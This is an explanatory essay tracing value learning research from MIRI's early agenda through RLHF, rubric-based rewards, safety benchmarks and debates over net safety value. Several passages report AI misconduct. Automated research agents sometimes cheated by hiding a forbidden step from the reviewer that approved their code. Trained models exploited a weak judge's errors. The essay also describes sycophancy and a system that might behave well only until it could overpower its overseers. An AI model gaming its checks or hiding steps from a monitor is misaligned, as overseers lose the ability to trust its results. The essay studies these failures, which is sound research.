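One argument for working on value learning was that people couldn't safely delegate it to AI systems. Better vision helps a system pursue nearly any goal, so people could eventually leave much of computer vision to an automated engineer. But they can't safely leave any problem to a system that has an incentive to deceive them. They also need to understand a task before they delegate it. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might one day ask an AI system for better approximations to Bayesian inference, because they already know what is being approximated. Asking it for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims"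 would be much riskier before anyone had worked out probability theory.

Value learning is hard to delegate to AI systems because a system with the wrong values would have no reason to correct them, and because nobody in 2014 could state exactly what it would mean to learn values well. Judged by this difficulty, it deserved more human effort than much of reliability research.

Value learning therefore seems to have received little attention mainly because it looked intractable. That was a sensible way for a handful of researchers to choose what to work on next, but tractability is weak evidence of importance, and a problem can stay intractable because hardly anyone has tried to solve it.

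### A broader list of questions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, drew on MIRI's agenda for a longer list for possible grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The long-term part of the list gives ethics about as much space as the stability of a system's goals, so not everyone in the field shared MIRI's emphasis.

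The questions themselves support the explanation that value learning received little attention because it is hard to make progress on. Several of the questions on goal stability are precise and come with papers to start from, such as whether an agent can trust a modified copy of itself without running into the Löbian obstacle, and which decision theory an agent would not want to change. Other questions on goal stability call for evidence about people, such as whether children keep their values as their abilities grow. The questions on ethics are much more open. They include whether ethical rules should limit what an agent does or be its main goal, and whether designers should write the rules down or have the system learn them from human behaviour, brains and writings. It is also an open question whose values the system should learn, and who decides.

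Answers would also be hard to test. Courage and love are complicated features of the world, and a simulation that leaves out the complications can't show whether a system has learned to value them. A simulation detailed enough to test this might contain beings whom the test could harm.

According to the survey, researchers had done little work on how learned human concepts would hold up in radically new situations, so both theory and experiments might be useful. MIRI would have asked first whether anyone could make progress on this.

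### Growing interest after 2015

By 2017, AI researchers outside MIRI were more interested in values than in designing highly reliable agents. Dewey reported in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that a few prominent researchers strongly supported work on value specification and corrigibility. Researchers and students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing papers on both topics. Stuart Russell had founded the center and made value alignment a central theme of his work. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers also found value specification and corrigibility more promising than highly reliable agent design.

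Interest in value alignment also grew beyond a few prominent supporters. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that researchers began publishing on the subject in earnest around 2015 and that publications have generally increased since. The spread of feedback training brought in many more people. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, took four influential papers on such training, published between 2017 and 2022, and collected 576 papers that cite them. They also point to government funding, such as the £15 million Alignment Project at Britain's AI Security Institute.

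Feedback training avoids the obstacle Soares described because it doesn't need rules for extracting preferences from a model of the operator. This kind of narrow value learning is no longer neglected, but ambitious value learning could still be.

### What researchers still leave out

Smart and colleagues kept 94 of the 576 papers, discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read each paper and answered questions about what it assumes values are. The table gives some of the results, with two measures of how well the annotators agreed. Kappa is 0 if the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

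| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators' agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Do not say whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The result about preferences is among the more dependable. The result about unchanging values is close to guesswork, because the annotators agreed on only about half of the papers. Smart and colleagues put the annotators' average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the mean of the fifteen figures they report is about 70 per cent.

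The choice of papers also shaped the results, because a sample that starts from feedback training will contain many papers that treat preferences as values. The review is good evidence about the literature on feedback training, but it doesn't cover everything written about learning values. Sotala's proposal that values are concepts with feelings attached, for example, appeared before any of the four starting papers.

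Using preferences in place of values loses information. A rater who picks the gentler of two letters to a grieving friend may care about kindness or only dislike bluntness, but the recorded choice is the same either way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the content of human values, and that people may hold values that can't be ranked on a single scale. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also criticises the assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is aligned with values.

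Smart and colleagues describe a trend they call "alignment without humans". Some researchers now use language models instead of people as raters, either because people are expensive and slow or because the researchers consider them unreliable judges of their own preferences. Alignment research can therefore expand while researchers learn little more about what people value.

McKinlay and colleagues ran a broader search with an earlier cutoff, using a database to find English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023. They screened the 734 results down to 128 papers and added 44 from the bibliographies of those papers. One person coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 and the full text of 85.

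The review found that most tests of value alignment rely on simulations or proofs. Researchers usually invent their own scenarios, which makes their methods hard to compare. In one game, an agent learns to throw a rubbish bag towards a bin instead of into another agent's path. Hardly anyone would favour throwing it into the other agent's path, so success reveals little about how the method would handle a real disagreement over values. Most of the studies that involved people only modelled their preferences, and just two had people examine or interact with a system to assess its alignment. The building experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, which came too late for the review, helps to fill this gap, although it involved no contested values.

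Neither review covers the most recent work, but both suggest that researchers still neglect much of what MIRI found intractable: what values are, whose values count and what to do when they conflict. Both also show a shortage of experiments with people, a gap that MIRI's agenda did not stress.

### Whether to solve values or obedience first

In *New year, new research agenda post*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner thinks people should solve value learning before they build superintelligent AI. He wants a way to model humans that includes their preferences about how they are modelled. For example, a smoker may want a system to treat his craving as an addiction, not a value. In Steiner's sketch, the system infers such preferences, adjusts its rules for interpreting humans to fit them slightly better, and repeats this.

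He argues that shortcuts around this work tend to fail. If designers assume that people can't be manipulated, a system that maximises what people seem to want will manipulate them, because their high ratings will look like proof that they love being deceived. Designers could forbid manipulation, but they would then have to define it, which already means denying that some of a person's choices reflect her values. Steiner expects many hidden problems like this one, and he thinks that at some point solving value learning becomes faster than dealing with each problem separately.

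He also expects the solution to reduce the extra work needed to make AI safe. A system able to interpret people could learn about them mostly from the data it already uses to learn about the world, without large amounts of specially collected feedback. Developers who prioritize safety would then fall only slightly behind their competitors.

Steiner's account of his work helps explain why few people work on value learning. He writes that if he had graduate students, he would have a hard time knowing what to tell them to do. He tried to turn his method into a game that others could play, but the first step requires players to think of a promising solution to the whole problem.

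The opposing view is that developers should first build systems that accept instructions and correction, and leave deeper questions about values for later. In a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues, Burns and colleagues wrote that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Soares and Fallenstein wanted both values and corrigibility, but their argument for corrigibility supports this order, because a system that lets people fix its mistakes gives them more than one attempt at getting its values right.

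Steiner does not fundamentally object to a period of human control, but he sees a circularity in using AI to bring it about, because a system powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI might itself already have to be aligned. Making a system obedient also doesn't settle whom it should obey. Soares warned that controllable superintelligence could put humanity's future in the hands of "a shockingly tiny group of people", and a perfectly corrigible system would do nothing to prevent this.

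Whether to pursue obedience or value learning first depends largely on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Steiner himself would put humans in control and hope for the best if it were very close. Writing in the early 2020s, he gave an even chance that it would arrive between 2031 and 2049, which he thought left time for speculative research. Developers who can't expect to finish value learning in time seem better off pursuing obedience first, because their mistakes about values stay correctable. This justifies postponing ambitious value learning, but some narrow value learning has to come early, since a system can't follow an instruction without working out what the person means by it.

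### Whether AI systems could do the neglected work

A shortage of human researchers would matter less if AI systems could take over the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they could, using ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, and chose its next attempt based on the resulting score.

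The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is 0 if any of its values is 0, so a method scored 0 if it left any benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

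The top-scoring methods reduced all ten failures, even on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their performance.

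Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent, or about 38, in which they detected cheating. In some of these, the agent hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated reviewer that had to approve its code.

This is evidence that people can delegate some repairs to narrow value learning. The work meets Soares and Fallenstein's requirement that people understand the task, because the benchmarks define success in advance. Chen and colleagues contrast such work with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement could let an AI researcher's errors go unnoticed.

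The benchmarks depend on judgements about values. Sycophancy benchmarks, for example, penalise a model that goes along with a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Someone had to decide that truth matters more than agreement in these cases, and an agent that raises the score does not test that decision. Ambitious value learning has no benchmark that settles what counts as success. If people accepted an AI system's theory of human values because they found it convincing, they would again face Soares's problem with persuasive arguments. Deception would also be harder to catch, because reviewers would have no fixed rules to check the theory against.

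Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods, and people then refine what the systems find. Under that arrangement, people still decide what a system should value.

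## How learned rewards have made AI systems more capable

A system that has learned what people want is often more useful to anyone who directs it, whatever their purpose, and that is a capability gain. Experiments clearly show that learned rewards can produce such gains, but some of the largest effects that people attribute to them are hard to measure.

### Tasks for which nobody can write a reward

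Reinforcement learning works well in games because games provide a score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no score. They proposed learning a score from a user's feedback, assuming that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For example, most people can recognise a backflip, even though few could program a robot to do one.

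In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The robot trained on a reward model fitted to their choices, while people went on comparing new clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. After about 1,300, an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background confused it.

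The researchers supplied the feedback for these behaviours themselves and had no score to check the results against, so they also used tasks with a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. When a program supplied error-free comparisons, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but did not catch up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game usually worked about as well as training on the program's comparisons, or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the true score, because people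 rewarded progress towards passing a car, whereas an agent exploring at random seldom passes one. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels at the American minimum wage. But people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they gave all their comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

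### Abilities that a model already has

Language models acquire most of their abilities before feedback training, by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Feedback can make those abilities easier to use. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with ideas for other stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Very little of the feedback data was in languages other than English, so InstructGPT probably didn't learn its French from the feedback.

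In the study's best-known result, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. The reinforcement learning run for the larger InstructGPT model used less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

Part of this advantage disappears if the user of GPT-3 writes a better prompt. When GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples, raters preferred InstructGPT only 71 per cent of the time. The formula that reward models use turns these percentages into gaps between scores:

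$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 0.90$$

If the raters' choices fit that formula, a good prompt closed about half of the gap without any training. This supports the view that feedback training mostly draws out existing abilities. The training is still a capability gain, because it also gives better answers to people who can't write such prompts.

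The comparison measures how much contractors liked the models' answers to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent. It doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge or better reasoning than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The larger InstructGPT models improved on that test. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21 per cent of the time against 41). Raters were therefore not responding only to a more agreeable style.

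The learned reward produced only part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3. Training the model to imitate human-written answers had already made its output better, and reinforcement learning with the learned reward then improved it further.

InstructGPT followed harmful instructions as well. When the researchers asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### Usable assistants and the investment they attract

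Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on feedback training was at that time a better investment than training larger models. Feedback training suited what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the requests in their data, while classification and question answering, which standard tests focus on, made up about 18 per cent. A small model that people prefer is also much cheaper to run than one with a hundred times as many parameters.

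ChatGPT, which followed InstructGPT, gained hundreds of millions of users. A product that popular attracts investment, which its developer can spend on larger models and more computing power. Feedback training may have raised capabilities more through this investment than by improving any single model, because the money also pays for research unrelated to human values.

The size of this effect is uncertain because ChatGPT also depended on a strong underlying model and an interface that anyone could use. To measure what learned rewards contributed, we would need to know how many people would have used a version trained only to imitate good answers, and how much investors would have invested in it. The sequence of events fits the claim that RLHF sped up AI development, but it also fits a smaller effect.

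### Parts that other systems can use

Some parts of a value learner are useful for other purposes. Leike and colleagues noted that if the reward model is separate from the agent, developers can replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the rest. Progress in reinforcement learning then carries over to tasks with no built-in score. A more capable agent can also be used to build a better reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes how the model's developers trained it further to make a learned judge.

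Value learning and other capabilities may also both draw on models of people. A system that can predict what someone wants, and where she is likely to go wrong, could use those predictions to teach or negotiate as well as to learn her values. The building experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues offers some support. Their assistant, which predicted the human's goal and next actions, built far more of the house than one trained to imitate an expert. But it also planned ahead, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from its model of the person.

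Not every part of value learning has raised performance. Christiano and colleagues tried a crude form of ambiguity identification, in which they trained several reward models and asked people about the clips where the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

### Losses on other tests

Feedback training can also make a model worse at things the feedback doesn't cover. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the other tests. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting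 model did not solve the problem.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF similarly reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, but a small loss remained.

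Models trained to reason step by step can lose some of their reasoning ability when developers make them safer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training made a model less safe, and that later safety training restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. If a model solves 80 per cent of a set of problems before safety training, the tax is 6 percentage points if it solves 74 per cent afterwards and zero if it solves 81 per cent.

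The size of the safety tax seems to depend on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. It also describes a method that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training.

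These losses don't cancel the gains, because the two appear on different tasks. Customers who want help with writing may not care that a model has become slightly worse at French translation. The losses do show that making a model more aligned is not the same as making it more capable. Safety training is also only one use of human feedback, and teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is less likely to improve its other work than teaching it to answer well.

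### Answers that a program can check

Since late 2024, developers have made AI systems much better at mathematics and coding by training them with rewards that involve no model of human values. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the code. *Judging the Judges* (2026) credits the method with recent progress in both fields.

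*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} + \text{format}$$

The accuracy part of the reward checked the final answer, which for a maths problem might have to appear in a box. The format part checked that the model had marked off its reasoning as instructed. During training, the model's responses grew longer as it learned to spend more time on reasoning. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

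Training with rewards from programs that check answers provides the strongest evidence against the view that rapid progress in capabilities requires value learning. People still have to decide which problems are worth solving, but the system can learn that a proof is wrong without inferring anything about their wishes. The approach is limited, however, because no program can check whether medical advice is clear and suited to the patient, or whether a report covers what its reader needs.

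### Judges and rubrics for everything else

For tasks like these, developers increasingly use another language model as a judge. They often give it a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to the particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

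$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer misses only the important one, the reward is $2.2/2.9 \approx 0.76$. If the only criterion is a match with a known solution, the formula gives the same reward as an automatic check.

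Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Their best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single overall score. Compared with using a judge that had no rubric, this improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test made up of medical conversations, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 30 to 32.1 points counts as 7 per cent.

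In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

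Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points compared with using the judge alone, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Rubrics written by people did no better than the best ones written by a model.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main HealthBench results, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would also score well. GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

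Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this concern directly. They trained models with either a weak judge, again GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, and had a panel of three leading models check the judges' decisions. At regular intervals they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic.

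The model trained with the weak judge improved at first, but its HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and then fell by a quarter of what it had gained. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving and reached 0.316.

A stronger judge did not help when the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model when grading with rubrics, but strong judges grading without them preferred the version from before training. The trained model covered more points but had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would lead us to expect this when an objective leaves out things people value. The panel members are also models, and they agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with each other.

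Other work from 2026 reports smaller but broader gains. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each rubric for tasks involving images into criteria that a program can check and criteria that need a judge. This method raised a model's results by 4.7 points over 15 benchmarks and beat training on automatic checks alone. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses programs to check logic and code, and models to check answers in science and mathematics, which raised results by an average of 2.0 per cent over a standard maths checker. For tasks without a correct answer, it uses a judge trained on preference pairs. An improved version of this judge added between 0.5 and 3 per cent on every benchmark. The paper reports both gains for an internal model.

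It is debatable how much of this counts as value learning. A criterion such as "mentions the maximum dose" mostly reflects medical knowledge, although its weight reflects a view about what matters. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is closer to value learning. It trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them, and rewards the judge for picking the answer marked as better in the preference data. *Judging the Judges* returns to an idea from the 2017 experiments by training with several judges at once and using their disagreement as part of the reward signal.

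### What safety benchmarks measure

If learned rewards make models more capable, a higher score on a test of "alignment" may show only that a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens, in order to identify differential progress, which advances safety faster than capabilities. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

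They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and found the weighted sum of results that varied most from model to model. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

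$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative value means more capable models tend to be less safe.

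For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The table shows their results for benchmarks related to values.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
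| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |

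Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguished tests of moral knowledge, where scores rose closely with capability, from tests of how models tend to behave, where they did not. This resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more sycophantic. The researchers warned against relying on the distinction without measuring how each new benchmark relates to capability, since even two versions of the same bias test gave opposite results.

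The correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena show that people prefer the answers of more capable models. But they compare finished models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show whether training a model on people's preferences makes it more capable. They are therefore better evidence about what the benchmarks measure than about the effects of value learning research. In InstructGPT, feedback made a small model more popular than a much larger one without making it better on every test.

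Later work mostly supports the warning about benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those testing the same capability usually rank models similarly. Tests labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and correlations between tests with the same label were frequently close to zero or negative. The tests may still be well made, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites similar disagreement among four AI agent safety benchmarks, and a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found recurring gaps between the behaviour measured and the risks claimed.

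Evidence about agents suggests that capability and safety are partly independent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training for safe behaviour made agents considerably less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. A more capable model can also count as less safe simply because it can do more. For example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) says that GPT-5 might help someone design a weapon, which the much older GPT-2 could not do.

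### The evidence for each part of value learning

| Part of value learning | Capability gain | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards learned from comparisons, for tasks with no written reward | Backflips from about 900 comparisons; nearly matched the true reward on eight robotics tasks | Strong for simulated robots, mixed for Atari games |
| Feedback training of language models | Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time | Strong for usefulness, weak for new knowledge or reasoning; losses on some other tests |
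| Assistants that many people can use | Investment in larger models and more computing | Circumstantial; the size of the effect is unknown |
| Models of people | An assistant built 26% of a house, against 3% for one that imitated an expert | Weak; one game, and planning also contributed |
| Asking about cases on which reward models disagree | No consistent gain in the 2017 experiments | Mixed |
| Learned judges | 0.5–3% from an improved judge | Moderate; the developers' own tests |
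| Rubrics | Up to 31% on a medical test and 7% on science questions; 4.7 points over 15 image benchmarks | Moderate; part of the gain can come from exploiting the judge or the rubric |
| Ambitious value learning | None measured | The proposals are theoretical, with no trained system to test |

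## Whether value learning research is a net gain for safety

Research that makes AI systems more capable may still be worth doing if it does more for safety. Whether value learning passes this test depends partly on how capability and alignment are defined. If capability means anything that makes a system more useful to whoever runs it, all alignment work is capability work, because people prefer systems that do what they want. If alignment is defined just as loosely, as doing what the user intends, then a faster chip improves alignment because it helps a chess program win more often, as its user intends.

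### What counts as alignment work

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, avoids both confusions by defining alignment more narrowly, as concerning what a system is trying to do and whether its designers intended that. Better chips and training algorithms help a system succeed at whatever it is trying to do, so they belong to capabilities.

Byrnes points to human sociopaths, some of whom are very competent but lack compassion. An AI system like that could do science, carry out complicated plans, and make money for its owners as long as they could control it. Developers can therefore build powerful systems without working out how to make them kind. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that the people trying hardest to build general AI with reinforcement learning are not thinking about which reward would make it care about people. He thinks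 such a reward may exist because human social instincts seem to do something similar, as he explains in *Reward Function Design*.

He also thinks safety researchers should avoid problems that others will almost certainly solve without them. His view suggests asking whether a piece of research affects what a system is trying to do, and whether commercial developers would do the research anyway. The answers vary considerably within value learning.

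A theory of what human values are, such as Sotala's or the one Steiner hopes for, is alignment work on both counts. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* has a similar aim. One of its questions is how closely two goals must match for a system that maximises one to behave acceptably by the standard of the other. An answer would help anyone who trains a model on an imperfect reward, but mainly by showing when not to trust it.

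A sample-efficient reward learner, which needs fewer human judgements to learn the same reward, is harder to classify as safety or capabilities research. It affects what a system tries to do, but developers also want it for every task that has no built-in score. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes criticises a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mostly from their own experience. The agent's reward would adapt to users' reports of how satisfied they were, so a little human data could guide a great deal of learning. The proposal is meant to produce more capable agents, but the same method would also let people correct an agent's goal with less effort.

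A production reward model, trained on the preferences of one product's customers, also affects what a system is trying to do. But the company needs the reward model to sell the product, so a safety researcher who helps build it adds little. A researcher can add more when customers like a fault. For example, OpenAI's users rated the sycophantic GPT-4o well, so commercial pressure alone might not have removed the flattery.

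Byrnes's claim of neglect would need further argument to apply to language models. When someone objected that AI companies work hard to make their models honest and cooperative, he replied that he had been discussing agents that plan with a learned model of the world, as some game-playing programs do, not language models. He left open whether RLHF would keep working for much more capable language models, and thought people should already be trying to find out.

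### MIRI's requirement

Soares and Fallenstein applied a similar test when they required MIRI's research to help with aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent systems in general. Many researchers were already improving capabilities, and Soares and Fallenstein feared that someone would build a powerful system long before anyone had the tools to use it safely.

They admitted that their own topics did not obviously pass. They wrote that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, and that a more intuitive list of alignment problems might focus more on value learning or on constraining AI systems. They agreed that progress on their topics might make intelligent systems easier to design. For example, an ideal decision theory could show engineers what a practical agent should approximate.

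Soares and Fallenstein defended this theory by arguing that it would help much more with making systems aligned than with making them powerful, because a developer who wants only a powerful system might manage without it. Their example was an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both copies will make the same choice, so the agent does better by cooperating. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends defection. They thought that a system with this flaw might still become smarter than humans, so ordinary AI research might never correct it.

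The success of RLHF reversed this ranking for narrow value learning. Learned rewards have made language models more useful, whereas developers built the leading systems without the theories MIRI wanted. Narrow value learning has so far had more general uses than MIRI's topics, even though it had looked more specific to alignment. But because developers have not applied MIRI's research, it has also done little for the safety of their systems. The original ranking may still be right for ambitious value learning, but nobody has a trained system on which to test it.

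### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended doing so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had never expected RLHF to be enough. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to get high ratings. He expected problems with this approach, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers.

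Christiano wanted researchers to work on fixing these problems. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He pursued RLHF partly to remove this objection.

Christiano thought the work had been worthwhile because researchers could now study the failures of a real method instead of arguing about them in advance. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, and developers still have to train the systems on the judge's expensive verdicts. Christiano added that if safety researchers avoided everything that makes AI useful, they would have little practice turning ideas into working systems when it mattered.

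He considered the downside small. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own contribution, so they are weak evidence about the effect of RLHF as a whole.

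Christiano argued that other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He also thought it made systems more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. He expected delaying it to be partly self-defeating, because people would underestimate what language models could do, discover it later, and then increase their spending more abruptly. He preferred the gradual path because he expected most effective safety research to happen when researchers can work with systems close to the dangerous level.

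One commenter doubted that such systems would help as much as Christiano hoped, because reckless developers could use them too. The commenter would have preferred people to agree not to rush forward at all.

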